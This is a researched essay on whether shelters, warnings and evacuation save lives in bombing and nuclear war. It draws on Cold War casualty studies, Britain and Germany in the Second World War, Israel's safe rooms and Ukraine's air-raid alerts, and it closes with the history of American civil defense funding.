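Fallout shelters would not prevent most deaths in a large attack on cities and industry. OTA reports that blast, heat and the initial burst of radiation would cause at least 80% of deaths in such an attack, whatever the population did. People near a target with enough protection to survive the blast would usually have enough to survive the fallout, and those without it would die before the fallout arrived. Evans (1990), in *Civil Defense Home Shelters*, cites a federal planning study with similar proportions for the United States: blast or heat would kill one civilian in three, and fallout one in 25. To save city residents, a government therefore had to evacuate them or build them blast shelters.

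### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union tried to do both, on a much larger scale than the United States. CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986), a memorandum by several American intelligence agencies, estimated that the program had about 150,000 full-time staff. Duplicating only the parts whose costs the agencies could estimate would have cost at least $4.5 billion a year, about three-quarters of it for personnel.

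Soviet plans put leaders first, essential workers second and everybody else third. The CIA estimated that the government most wanted to protect about 179,000 officials, some of them in deep complexes under Moscow with their own subway lines. Shelters had room for only 11.2% of the urban population in 1984, and at the existing rate of construction the figure would have reached 11.5% by 1994.

Nearly everyone else would have to leave. The CIA counted as many as 331 cities and some 92 million people to evacuate. According to OTA, each city resident had an assigned area on a collective farm, and each farmer had a list of the people to take in. Where there was no protection against fallout, the evacuees would build simple shelters. The planners wanted these shelters at least 40 kilometers from the city.

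Weinstein (1983), in *The Strategic Implications of Civil Defense*, doubted that a Soviet evacuation would go as planned. No divided highway connected any two Soviet cities, most railroads had a single track, and the trains might be carrying troops when the order came. About 17 million people were supposed to walk 30 miles (48 kilometers) and then dig shelters, which would be hard for the old and the sick even if they didn't have to carry two weeks' worth of food and water. The Soviet Union had never rehearsed a full evacuation of a major city. The CIA found ordinary citizens apathetic and inclined to treat exercises as social occasions, though it thought most would probably obey orders in a crisis.

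### Why the estimates disagreed

The estimates in the table are all for large American attacks on the Soviet Union, which then had about 250 million people. The CIA counted casualties, meaning both deaths and injuries, while the others counted only deaths. Boeing, the aerospace company, gave percentages, which the table also shows as numbers of people.

| Source | What the population does | Result |
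|---|---|---|
| Several government studies | Stays in the cities | 50 to 100 million deaths |
| CIA, 1978 | Worst case | Well over 100 million casualties |
| CIA, 1978 | Prepares for a week | Low tens of millions of casualties |
| Boeing, 1977 | Walks for a day, does not dig | 27%, or about 68 million deaths |
| Boeing, 1977 | Walks for a day and digs | 4%, or about 10 million deaths |
| Boeing, 1977 | Evacuates fully, no fallout protection | 8%, or about 20 million deaths |
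| Boeing, 1977 | Evacuates fully and digs | 2%, or about 5 million deaths |
| ACDA, 1978 | Evacuates | 25 to 35 million deaths |
| ACDA, 1978 | Evacuates, and the United States attacks the evacuees | About 50 million deaths, or 70 to 85 million if it uses its reserve weapons at ground level |

Much of the spread comes from differences in warning time. The CIA expected a few days of evacuation and sheltering to cut casualties by more than half, and a full week to cut them much further. But evacuees still on the road are neither far from the targets nor sheltered, and a 1978 interagency study calculated that an attack halfway through the evacuation would kill 30 million more people than an attack after it was complete. *Memorandum From Samuel Huntington of the National Security Council Staff* summarized that study for the president's national security adviser.

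Soviet leaders would have had reasons to hesitate before ordering an evacuation, even though they struck first in most of these scenarios and so could choose when to begin it. OTA notes that an evacuation might provoke an American attack, or be only half finished when one came, and that a long evacuation would disrupt the economy. Weinstein points out that it would also have prompted the United States to send its submarines to sea and disperse its bombers, making American retaliation more destructive.

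By Boeing's own figures, 27% of people who walked for a day and did not dig shelters would have died. Digging would have cut that to 4%, and full evacuation without digging would have cut it to 8%. Tests by Oak Ridge National Laboratory gave the optimists some support, because American families with tools and instructions built adequate fallout shelters in 24 to 36 hours. But those families had not walked 30 miles first, and frozen or muddy ground would have made the work much harder. ACDA assumed that between one-third and two-thirds of evacuees would have little protection against fallout.

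This assumption may explain most of the gap between Boeing and ACDA. If one-third of Boeing's walkers failed to dig, about 29 million people would die (12% of the population). If two-thirds failed, about 48 million would die (19%). The first figure falls within ACDA's estimate of 25 to 35 million deaths for an evacuated population. The two studies used different data and different attacks, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that Boeing and ACDA disagreed more about what tired and frightened people would manage to do than about the physics.

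ACDA's highest figures depend on the attacker's response. An attacker who wants to kill evacuees can aim reserve weapons at the places where they have gathered and explode them on the ground to produce more fallout. How many weapons this takes depends on the quality of the shelters, according to *Influence of civil defense on strategic countervalue fatalities*, which modeled such an attack. (Whether the possibility made the whole effort pointless is a strategic argument, and a later section takes it up.)

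Seventy to 85 million deaths is about as many as the other studies expected if nobody left the cities, so ACDA's figure seems to show that evacuation achieves nothing. The comparison isn't quite fair, because in those other studies the attacker was aiming at industry and military targets. An attacker who is out to kill people would also kill more of them if they stayed at home. The interagency study made the like-for-like comparison for the mid-1980s:

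| | Attacker does not aim at people | Attacker aims at people |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet survivors, population in place | 60–65% | 50–65% |
| Soviet survivors, population evacuated | 80–90% | 70–80% |

On these figures, an attack on the evacuees would have killed 20% to 30% of the population, or very roughly 55 to 80 million people. That is close to ACDA's estimate, although Huntington says ACDA dissented vigorously from almost everything in the study. Evacuation would still have left more people alive than staying put, at least for the first few weeks.

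The same study examined an American evacuation program that would cost $925 million more over five years than existing plans. Using the middle of each range, Huntington calculated that it would add 55 million survivors, at a cost of about $17 each. If a life is valued at $10 million, the program would be worth its cost if the probability of war were at least about 1 in 600,000. If the program added a hundred times fewer survivors, that threshold would still be only 1 in 6,000. Cost was therefore a weak objection to evacuation planning. The stronger objections were that it might make war more likely and that the people it saved might die soon afterwards.

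### What the calculations left out

All these estimates cover only the first weeks after an attack. ACDA's simulations include only deaths within 30 days, and the CIA's 1986 estimate covers about six weeks. The CIA estimated at least 162 million casualties with little or no civil defense and at least 30 million with full sheltering and evacuation, not counting the effects of food shortages and disease.

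By the estimates in ACDA's paper, between 30 and 50 million people would be injured, and the country would lose 80% of its urban hospitals. Damage to railroads and other transport would hold up the distribution of supplies for two months or more, and many people would have to leave their shelters early to look for food and water. More than half of all grazing animals would die, and an attack in the growing season could destroy up to 30% of crops.

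OTA expected conditions to keep getting worse for some time after the fighting stopped, as survivors used up stocks faster than damaged industries could replace them. It thought this might kill tens of millions more people. Boeing was more hopeful about industry, because in its tests, sandbags and similar measures had protected machinery well enough for early repair. Weinstein replied that a factory also needs electricity, fuel, raw materials and railroads, and that the Soviet Union could not protect most of these.

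Saving people from the explosions would not have been enough. Some analysts argued that a large number of survivors would exhaust the stockpiles and slow the recovery, while others considered manpower a country's most basic resource. Huntington answered that any judgment about life 30 days after a nuclear war was "90 percent conjecture", and that modest protection that might work was better than none. That is a fair argument for a cheap program, but it doesn't make the estimate of 55 million additional survivors any more certain.

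The largest omission was probably the effect on climate. Burning cities produce black smoke, and intense fires can carry it into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out. There it absorbs sunlight for years, cooling the surface and shortening growing seasons. ACDA's 1979 paper mentions changes in climate only as a very uncertain possibility. Scientists began publishing on smoke and "nuclear winter" in the early 1980s, and by 1986 the CIA cited uncertainty about the climate as one reason for not assessing the Soviet Union's longer-term recovery.

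The best-known recent estimate, published by Xia, Robock and colleagues in *Nature Food* in 2022, is that more than 5 billion people could die of hunger after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Most of the deaths would be in countries that no bomb had hit. The estimate combines climate, crop and fishery models, and it depends heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a smaller India–Pakistan war and found that far too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause severe worldwide cooling. Robock and others objected that the simulated area contained too little fuel.

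If the higher soot estimates are even roughly right, the last factor in L, the share of protected people who survive the aftermath, would be small after any war in which hundreds of cities burned. Two weeks of food in a shelter would not get people through several failed harvests. Large food reserves and cold-tolerant crops might, but the calculations of the 1970s mostly left them out.

### Where shelters would have saved many people, and where few

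Fallout shelters would have done the most good in an attack on missile silos and other remote military targets. To destroy hardened silos, attackers have to explode weapons near the ground, which spreads heavy fallout over places the blast doesn't reach. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a major attack on nuclear forces could kill as many as 20 million people. Many of them would have had time to reach a basement, and better shielding and supplies could have saved a large share of those who did. Most cities and farms would also have survived to support them, though some targets, such as bomber and submarine bases, were near towns.

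If a single nuclear weapon exploded near the ground, FEMA's planners think that sheltering downwind could spare hundreds of thousands of people a significant dose of radiation. The rest of the country could send help, although the planners expect little of it to arrive in the first day.

The value of shelters and evacuation is more doubtful for a large attack on industry and military targets after a week of warning. Evacuating people and digging shelters could have kept tens of millions alive for the first month, but nobody could say how many of them would have been alive a year later. The number might have been low if there had been large city fires.

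Fallout shelters and evacuation plans would have saved relatively few people in a surprise attack on cities. Only people already close to a blast shelter would have had much chance of surviving, and Soviet blast shelters had space for about one in nine city dwellers. Most of the blast shelters in central Moscow would probably have failed under the 60 warheads in ACDA's simulation.

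## Shelters, warnings and evacuation under real bombardment

Britain and Germany used their air-raid shelters for years, and Israel and Ukraine have used theirs this decade, so investigators could count who died and sometimes establish where they were at the time. Protection close to people's homes clearly saved lives. But in Britain and Israel, poor aim or interception seems to have prevented more deaths than the shelters did.

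### The forecast and the toll in Britain

In 1924 the Air Staff, the heads of Britain's air force, concluded from the raids on London in 1917 and 1918 that each ton of bombs would kill or injure 50 people. Whenever the expected tonnage rose, officials multiplied it by 50 again. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number came from, according to *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of British social policy in the war. That year a government committee assumed a 60-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The Air Raid Precautions Department later raised the multiplier to 72 because of reports from Barcelona, where 42 tons of bombs had caused about 3,000 casualties in March 1938.

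Titmuss compares the forecasts with the outcome in another chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs on large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Heaviest day's bombing of London | 3,500 tons | Under 1,200 tons, even by German claims |
| Houses destroyed or beyond repair | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |
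| People made homeless | Hardly considered | 2.25 million by June 1941 |

Germany dropped about 71,000 tons of bombs on Britain during the war. At 50 casualties per ton, they would have caused about 3.5 million casualties, twelve times the actual 295,000. The large cities had fewer than 50 casualties per ton, which explains roughly a factor of three. The remaining factor of four is probably mostly due to bombs that fell on fields, villages and thinly populated suburbs.

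The mistaken forecast also led the authorities to prepare for the wrong problems. The Ministry of Health issued a million burial forms in April 1939, and London's police commissioner asked for 17,000 troops to prevent panic. A committee of psychiatrists expected mental casualties to outnumber physical ones by three to one, which would have meant 3 to 4 million patients in six months. That wave of patients never came. Homelessness overwhelmed the authorities instead, because a ton of bombs on a city killed four or five people but drove about 115 from their homes, 35 of them permanently.

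### British shelters and evacuation

Before the war, the government began distributing the Anderson shelter, a small corrugated steel hut that a family sank into the garden and covered with earth. According to Spartacus Educational's *Morrison Shelters*, most people in industrial areas had no garden for one. From March 1941 they could get a Morrison shelter, a heavy steel table with wire sides that stood in the living room and that a family could sleep under. Communal shelters included basements, brick buildings in the street, Underground stations and railway arches. An arch held between 60 and 150 people, by Basildon Heritage's account, and was dangerous when bombers targeted the railway.

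Most Londoners used none of these shelters. In a census in November 1940, 27% of those interviewed used Anderson shelters, 9% public shelters and 4% Underground stations. The rest were on night duty or slept at home. These percentages are only approximate, because *Airraid Shelters*, a newspaper report from July 1941, gives twice as many users for public shelters as for domestic ones in the same month.

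Wartime investigators examined 44 badly damaged houses where 136 people had been inside Morrison shelters. Three people died, all in a house that took a direct hit. Another 13 were seriously injured, and the other 120 had slight injuries or none. These are good results for such badly damaged houses, but without comparable casualty figures for people elsewhere in similar houses, nobody can tell how many of the 120 the shelters saved.

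The census gives a rough upper limit on how many casualties all the shelters together prevented. If 40% of people were in shelters and all of them were perfectly safe, every casualty came from the other 60%, and without shelters the rate would have been 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times as high. In the large cities, that would mean 25 to 33 casualties per ton, still well below the forecast of 50. Nearly 44,000 people died in the raids of 1940 and 1941, so the shelters would have saved at most about 29,000 lives, assuming that the whole country behaved like London and that people who used shelters lived in no more danger than those who didn't. That is a large number, but much smaller than the gap of 540,000 between the forecast and the actual death toll.

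Shelters also caused deaths. In March 1943, after an air-raid siren sounded, a crowd hurrying into an Underground station in east London fell on the stairs, though no bomb had landed nearby. The crush killed 173 people, 44 of them children, according to the Home Secretary's figures in Hansard, the record of Parliament.

Evacuation worked well for those who stayed away. About 1.5 million people, mostly children and mothers, left the cities under the government's scheme in September 1939. No bombers came that autumn, and about 900,000 of them had gone home by January, months before the heavy raids began. Children still died at relatively low rates during the bombing, largely because so many were in the countryside. Titmuss found that even a short move helped, because the casualty rate in London fell steeply within a few miles of the center.

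### Did the gas masks deter gas?

By the Munich crisis of September 1938, the British government had about 38 million gas masks for civilians. Germany never dropped gas on British cities, and some people have credited the masks, since a gas attack achieves much less against a population that has them. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, both against people who mostly had no masks, which gives this explanation some support.

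Unlike Britain, those people also could not retaliate with gas. In 1942 Churchill publicly threatened to use it on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Germany had invented nerve gas and the Allies had none, but Hitler's advisers told him in 1943 that the Allies probably had it too. German bombers also did not drop gas on Warsaw, Rotterdam or Belgrade, where civilians were generally less well equipped than in London. Fear of retaliation explains this restraint better than the masks do, though the masks may have added a little to that fear by making Britain harder to intimidate.

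### Bunkers and firestorms in Germany

Germany suffered far heavier bombing. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large team the American government sent to study its effects, estimated that the bombing had killed at least 305,000 German civilians, wounded 780,000 and left 7.5 million homeless.

From late 1940 the German government built concrete bunkers in its cities, many of them above ground, with walls and roofs often more than a meter thick. They withstood all but the heaviest bombs, and people inside them survived while the surrounding districts burned down. But the bunkers had room for only a minority of city residents. Most people went to the cellars of their apartment buildings, where they had propped up the ceilings and knocked openings through to the cellars next door.

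A cellar like this gave fair protection against blast and falling walls but very little against a large fire. In late July 1943, British bombers started so many fires in the crowded eastern districts of Hamburg that they merged into a firestorm, a single blaze whose rising heat draws in air from all sides at hurricane speed. Many people who stayed in their cellars died of heat or carbon monoxide, often with no visible injury, and many who left late died in the streets. The Survey's medical investigators identified carbon monoxide as one of the main causes of death in the great fire raids. The Hamburg raids killed roughly 37,000 people, according to later estimates, compared with 554 in the big raid on Coventry in 1940.

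Most residents of the firestorm area survived, many because they had left their cellars before the fires joined. The usual instruction to stay under cover until the all-clear was good advice while bombs were falling, but following it soon became deadly, and few people in a cellar could tell when they needed to leave.

### Reinforced rooms in Israel

In early 1991 Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel. The Israeli army expected gas, so it told people to put on masks and sit in a room sealed with plastic sheeting and tape instead of going down to a shelter. The warheads contained ordinary explosives. Israeli doctors later attributed two deaths directly to the missiles, seven to suffocation in masks that people had put on wrongly, and four to heart attacks.

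Strong basement shelters were often too far away, and the sealed rooms that people could reach quickly were weak, so Israel put a strong room inside the apartment. JNS dates the directive that requires one in every new home to 1991. The room, called a *mamad* in Hebrew, has reinforced concrete walls, a steel shutter and a door that seals against gas. Most families use it as a bedroom or study in peacetime.

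The largest test of these rooms up to then came in June 2025, when Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles in 12 days. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that 36 struck populated areas and that 31 people died. The first 14 people killed had all been outside shelters, according to The Times of Israel's *All 14 people killed were not in bomb shelters* (2025). On the last day of the war, The Jerusalem Post (2025) counted 28 deaths, seven of them in safe rooms: two in Petah Tikva and five in Beersheba. (Human Rights Watch counts only four deaths in Beersheba.)

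The clearest evidence that safe rooms work comes from individual buildings. The missile in Petah Tikva hit a fourth-floor safe room directly, which the rooms are not designed to withstand. According to The Times of Israel's *Army says safe rooms still best against Iranian missiles*, people in the safe rooms above and below were unharmed, but someone on the floor above who had not gone into the safe room died. In the Palestinian town of Tamra, Human Rights Watch interviewed a man who found one daughter alive in a second-floor safe room, while his wife, two other daughters and sister-in-law died one floor up.

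Seven deaths out of 28 may seem a lot for people in protected rooms, but more people were probably inside than outside. If s is the share of people in protected spaces, the death rate outside was higher than the rate inside by a factor of

(21 / (1 − s)) / (7 / s) = 3s / (1 − s)

Being outside was three times as dangerous as being inside if half the population was inside, and twelve times as dangerous if 80% was. The true share probably lay somewhere between. Myers-JDC-Brookdale's *Preferences and Protective Spaces among the Israeli public during Operation "Roaring Lion"* (2026) reports that 82% of 1,000 Israelis surveyed that March said they always or usually took shelter, but that figure includes people who had only a stairwell or an inner room to go to.

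The same figures roughly separate the effects of shelters from those of air defense. Alma Research and Education Center's *Summary of Iran-Israel War on the Israeli Front* gives an interception rate of 86%, so without interceptors about seven times as many missiles would have got through.

| June 2025 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| What happened (early count) | 28 |
| No protected spaces, if half the people had been using them | 42 |
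| No protected spaces, if 80% had been using them | 105 |
| Protected spaces but no interception | 200 |

On these assumptions, protected spaces saved between 14 and 77 lives and interception saved about 170. These estimates are crude because safe rooms are mostly in newer buildings, which may be sturdier anyway, and the intercepted missiles might not have been as deadly as the ones that landed. Luck also mattered, because only eight missiles killed any civilians, by Alma's count. Staff at Beersheba's main hospital had already cleared much of a surgical building when a missile struck its roof, and nobody died.

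War with Iran resumed on February 28, 2026. Israel's Home Front Command, the military branch that protects civilians, now aimed to send a general alert 10 to 20 minutes before impact and sound a siren about 90 seconds before. Early in the war, when only one person had died, The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that the command credited this procedure with making the country far safer. On March 1 a missile hit a synagogue in Beit Shemesh and the public shelter beneath it, which met all the official standards, killing nine people. According to reports that Airwars (2026) collected, two were inside the shelter, one was on the stairs and six were outside, although the family of one boy says that rescuers found him inside.

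The army counted 24 deaths on the home front by the April ceasefire, some of them from rockets fired by Hezbollah in Lebanon (The Jerusalem Post). The Jerusalem Institute of Justice (2026), an advocacy group, puts the number of missiles at 650. Deaths per missile were therefore lower than in 2025, but this doesn't show that the earlier alerts saved lives, because one strike in each war killed nine people, and some of the 2026 missiles scattered small bomblets instead of carrying one large warhead.

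All Israel News' *At least 42 killed, over 7,000 injured in Israel* (2026) reports that a family of four in Haifa and a man in Nahariya were killed because they did not reach a shelter in time, and that others died in accidents while running to one. Hospitals admitted about 7,500 people, including soldiers, but the army counted only 683 wounded on the home front. Falls and panic on the way to shelters probably account for part of the difference. Iran has not entirely stopped firing missiles. It fired 22 in one night in June, according to Heritage Florida Jewish News' *In pictures* (2026).

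About 3.2 million Israelis, a third of the population, have no standard protected space, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Compilation of Reports on Government Bodies' Handling of Emergency Situations* (2026). Because the rule requiring protected space covers only new homes, protection depends heavily on where people live and what they can afford. Half of non-Jewish Israelis have no shelter, according to The Jewish Independent. Arab citizens make up about a fifth of the population, but Ynet's *One-third of Israelis lack adequate protection against missile attacks, report warns* reports that only 37 of the country's 11,775 public shelters are in Arab localities, and eight of those are unusable. *Shelter Failure* (Sadeh, 2026) compares the town of Karmiel, which has one public shelter for every 375 residents, with two neighboring Arab towns that have one for every 15,000. Some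 Bedouin villages in the Negev desert rely on concrete pipes from charities.

### Alerts and fatigue in Ukraine

*Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track, minute by minute, how people responded to more than 3,000 local air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. It compared how far the devices moved in the ten minutes before each alert and the 30 minutes after. Movement was normal until the alert and then rose sharply, so people were evidently reacting to the alert and not to something they had already heard or seen.

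Van Dijcke and colleagues used data from the early months to measure how much casualties fell when people moved more. They estimated that there would have been 1,617 more casualties if nobody had moved, equal to 45% of those recorded. If some people would have taken cover even without an alert, the estimate falls to 1,269, or 35%. These figures are about 31% and 26% of all the casualties that would have occurred without the alerts.

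The evidence that people moved is stronger than the evidence about casualties. Movement and safety are correlated, but places where people moved more may have been safer for other reasons. Someone whose phone stays still may also be in a cellar already.

The response weakened a great deal as the war went on. People might have found shelter closer to home, or learned which alerts to ignore, and neither would have been a cause for concern. Van Dijcke and colleagues tested both explanations:

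- Altitude readings from the phones showed people going down to lower levels in March and April, but hardly at all by late summer, so they had not simply switched to nearby basements.
- The decline was almost the same among people who were away from home and could not easily have sheltered in their own hallway.
- It was about as steep in places with few false alarms as in places with many.
- By the later months, the response was weakest where people had recently spent the most time under alert.

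They attributed the last result to alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less the longer the alarms go on. If people had kept responding as they did at the start, another 8% to 15% of the recorded casualties could have been avoided. Fatigue was partly reversible, since the response was about 50% stronger on days when the government had also issued a special nationwide warning. Londoners had far more time to grow tired of sirens. Titmuss counted 1,224 alerts there during the war, an average of one every 36 hours for more than five years.

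Later research on phone warnings points in a similar direction. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (2025) used mobile network data from Chile, where a disaster had killed 137 people. According to The Living Library's summary of what appears to be the same study, the first alerts reduced phone connections in the area by 80% within 90 minutes, while later messages had less effect. Most of the people who were willing to leave had probably gone by then, so the weaker effect doesn't necessarily mean that people had tired of the alerts.

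For evacuation, knowing where to go seems to matter more than knowing the danger. Only 15% of Ukrainians had even a rough plan before the invasion, according to ZOiS's *Evacuation Decisions*, yet 38% left their homes in the first five months. *Saving Lives During War* (Pompeo, 2025) tested evacuation messages on 2,006 Ukrainians, who rated messages with a clear plan as much more effective. Changes in the wording made little difference. The experiment measured opinions about the messages and did not test whether people would leave home.

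It is hard to tell from total casualties whether Ukraine's shelters and alerts still work. Russia launched over ten times as many missiles and attack drones in June 2025 as in June 2024, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — June 2025* (2025). Civilian casualties in the first half of 2025 were only about 56% higher than a year earlier, according to its *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — June 2026* (2026). They rose another 37% in the first half of 2026. Sheltering could explain why casualties rose so much less than launches in 2025, but interception, decoy drones and the choice of targets could explain it just as easily.

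### The conditions for success

Shelters saved the most people when they were nearby, warning came at least a minute or two ahead, and the attack was limited. How close a shelter must be depends on the warning time. In 90 seconds someone walking briskly covers about 130 meters, which is plenty to reach a room in the apartment but may not be enough to reach a public shelter two blocks away, especially with stairs. Myers-JDC-Brookdale found that Israelis with a protected room in their apartment or on their floor were more likely than others to follow instructions.

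London's experience in 1944 suggests how much warnings reduced casualties. The V-1 flying bomb was slow enough for sirens to sound before it arrived. The V-2 rocket carried a warhead of about the same weight but flew faster than sound, so nobody had time to take cover. The Ministry of Home Security's *A comparison of the expected number of casualties per bomb* (1944) concluded from a survey of shelters in one London borough that a rocket caused one and a half to two times as many casualties as a flying bomb. The rocket also hit the ground much harder, so the lack of warning may explain only part of the difference.

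The size of the attack matters because even a good shelter depends on help from outside. Israel's Home Front Command had about 25,000 soldiers on duty at the height of the 2026 war, and the whole war produced 25 sites of major destruction, so rescuers could start digging at each site within minutes or hours. In Hamburg, the fire kept rescuers out of whole districts while people were suffocating in the cellars. After a nuclear explosion near the ground, fallout could keep rescuers out for days.

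## Who pays for shelters, and why some countries kept building

A shelter near home has to be built before an attack, so somebody has to pay for it in peacetime, possibly decades in advance. American civil defense officials asked Congress for the money year after year and mostly didn't get it. Switzerland and Finland required the owners of new buildings to include shelters, and together they now have shelter space for more than 13 million people.

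### What the American agency asked for

*American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1985) follows the program through eight presidencies. Blanchard was a planner at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which by then ran civil defense, and believed civil defense could save tens of millions of lives. Blanchard was nevertheless hard on the people in charge.

In 1951, during the Korean War, the new Federal Civil Defense Administration asked Congress for $403 million. It wanted $250 million of this to begin finding and improving shelter space in the cities most likely to be attacked, and building more where there was too little. Congress granted $31.75 million.

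The front in Korea was stabilizing by then, and leading members of the appropriations committees thought that shelters were a job for states and towns. The agency also damaged its own case. Its director, Millard Caldwell, said that a comprehensive system would cost $300 billion but could not say how many lives it would save. The figure was a guess at the cost of deep blast shelters for everybody, which the agency never intended to build. Opponents in Congress kept treating it as the price of a barely adequate system, which made any smaller sum look pointless. When the House committee asked how the agency had arrived at $250 million, an official answered that it had seemed a good first start. In terms of the break-even formula, the agency had given a cost (C) but no estimate of lives saved (L). The agency asked for the same amount in each of the next two years, and Congress refused both times.

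| Budget | Requested | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request, 1951 | $403 million | $31.75 million | 8% |
| Kennedy's additional request, 1961 | $207.6 million | $207.6 million | 100% |
| Fiscal year 1963 | $695 million | about $100 million | about 15% |
| Johnson's first year | $358 million | $105.2 million | 29% |
| Johnson's last year | $77.3 million | $60.5 million | 78% |
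| Fiscal year 1977 | $76 million | $87 million | 114% |
| Fiscal year 1983 | $252 million | $147.8 million | 59% |
| Fiscal year 1984 | $253 million | $169 million | 67% |

Except in 1961, Congress granted between $32 million and $169 million a year in this period, regardless of how much was requested. The share of the request that it granted rose in the late 1960s, mainly because the Defense Department, which had taken over the program, no longer requested much. Under President Nixon the budget stayed near $80 million a year while inflation steadily reduced what it could buy.

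### Plans that new weapons overtook

The plan for city shelters lasted about two years. After the Soviet Union exploded a hydrogen weapon in 1953, Caldwell's successor, Val Peterson, concluded that cities were doomed and people would have to leave them. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showed that deadly fallout could cover thousands of square miles, so evacuees might drive into it. The government still stuck with evacuation through 1955. Under one plan, people would dig trenches beside highways and cover them with tarpaper, which would have kept fallout particles off their skin but stopped almost none of the gamma radiation.

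The agency then reversed itself and proposed a shelter system costing $32 billion. In April 1957 President Eisenhower appointed a panel, known as the Gaither committee, to study the proposal. The panel widened its study to all of national defense. It gave first priority to bombers and missiles but also recommended spending $25 billion over several years on fallout shelters. That was about $145 per American, or roughly a third of a year's federal spending. The panel expected the shelters to prevent nearly half the casualties in a nuclear war and could find no other defense likely to save more lives for the money.

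Eisenhower rejected a huge shelter program because he wanted a balanced budget and was trying to ease tensions with the Soviet Union, which the program might have made harder. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957. Such a missile would arrive about half an hour after launch, too soon to evacuate a city. The government responded with a national plan under which states and towns would create the shelters and Washington would advise them.

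President Kennedy told Congress in May 1961 that civil defense was insurance against an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accident, and that it could not deter a deliberate attack. His program was much cheaper than Gaither's because it began by looking for basements and other spaces in existing buildings that already gave protection against fallout. Congress granted the full $207.6 million he requested during the Berlin crisis that summer.

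In September 1961, the House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* said the public's new interest seemed "more substantial and enduring than at any time in the past". By early 1962 that interest had fallen almost to its pre-crisis level. Kennedy was dismayed by the public quarrel over private shelters and had decided to pursue the program quietly, a change that members of Congress noticed.

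By Kennedy's death in November 1963, the survey had still located 110 million shelter spaces, more than twice as many as anyone had expected. Owners had approved 70 million of them for immediate use, and the government had stocked 14 million with supplies. The country had about 189 million people, so there were usable spaces for 37% of them and stocked spaces for 7%. Appropriations for the two years came to roughly $300 million, or less than $3 for each space located. Coverage varied widely between places. Roberts cites a finding that in October 1962 North Carolina had licensed public spaces for only 2.8% of its residents.

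Some places had no basements to use as shelters, so the administration wanted to pay hospitals, schools and other nonprofit institutions to include public shelters for at least 50 people. The House passed a bill to allow this in September 1963, after long hearings had won over a skeptical subcommittee and its chairman. But Representative Albert Thomas, whose own subcommittee controlled the money, cut the year's request from $346.9 million to $87.8 million and barred the agency from spending any of it on the shelter survey or on stocking shelters. He thought the country's corner drugstores already held enough supplies.

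In the Senate, Henry Jackson would not proceed without a clear sign that President Johnson wanted the bill. Stewart Pittman, who ran the program, had a note drafted for Johnson to sign. Pittman still had no answer on March 2, 1964, so he telephoned the White House from outside the hearing room. The White House promised to call back but never did, and Jackson shelved the bill. Jackson said publicly that Congress should decide on shelters and missile defense together. Pittman resigned a few days later.

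Blanchard treats that day as the turning point, but the unsigned note may not have changed the outcome, because Representative Thomas would probably have refused the money even if the Senate had passed the bill. The Vietnam War and the growing acceptance of assured destruction (the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after being struck first) then reduced support within the administration too.

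In 1972 a reorganized civil defense agency put off further marking and stocking of shelters until a crisis. Three years later it began planning for crisis relocation, the evacuation of cities before an expected attack. No new weapon forced this reversal. In 1971 Congress's auditors had concluded that fallout shelters could still save millions of people despite larger nuclear arsenals, and had recommended improving them. Evacuation plans were attractive because they cost little unless they were used. New weapons explain the reversals of the 1950s fairly well, but after 1961 the plans changed more because of politics and money.

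The Reagan administration proposed to complete the relocation plans and other measures in seven years for $4.2 billion. The House appropriations committee replied that it did not believe relocation would work.

### Floods and fires as a second purpose

States had been using civil defense for ordinary disasters almost from the start, and by 1955, 39 states and the District of Columbia allowed it. FEMA, formed in 1979, later made this a national approach called all-hazards emergency management. Planners prepare the functions needed in most emergencies, such as warning, communications, evacuation and medical care, and use them in a tornado, a chemical accident or a nuclear attack.

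Roberts regards the civil defense program's usefulness in peacetime disasters as its real success and concedes that the shelters would not have protected the country. When a fire destroyed hundreds of homes in the Bel-Air district of Los Angeles, the city directed its response from civil defense command posts. When Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, local civil defense workers ran shelters for tens of thousands of people. In neighboring St. Bernard Parish, 30,000 of the 40,000 residents had to leave their homes.

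These cases show that the organizations were useful, but not that they did better than an agency designed for floods would have. At least 75 people died in Betsy. The physicist Edward Teller, a strong supporter of civil defense, complained that people had only 20 minutes from when they first noticed the water until it was over their heads. The city's civil defense director insisted that the city had been prepared two days ahead and that people had adequate warning. Roberts points out that later hurricanes killed many more people in the region, but those were different storms. In Portland, Oregon, civil defense did so badly in a storm in October 1962 that the city abolished it. The fire and police departments took over its underground command center, which somewhat supports Roberts's view that the useful parts outlived the program.

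Civil defense's second purpose, preparing for peacetime disasters, did not protect its budget either. Blanchard found that in the 1970s many local directors lost interest in nuclear attack, and the federal agency became lax about checking how they spent its money. In 1975 the president's budget office tried to cut the program by about half, arguing that it had become too focused on peacetime disasters, which were the states' responsibility. When FEMA presented its all-hazards approach in 1983, the chairmen of two House subcommittees thought the agency had changed little besides the names.

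Roberts is probably right that disaster readiness was the program's main lasting benefit, since so little else lasted. That readiness came from the local staff, volunteers and command centers, all of which the country could have had without a shelter survey.

### Three countries that wrote shelters into the building rules

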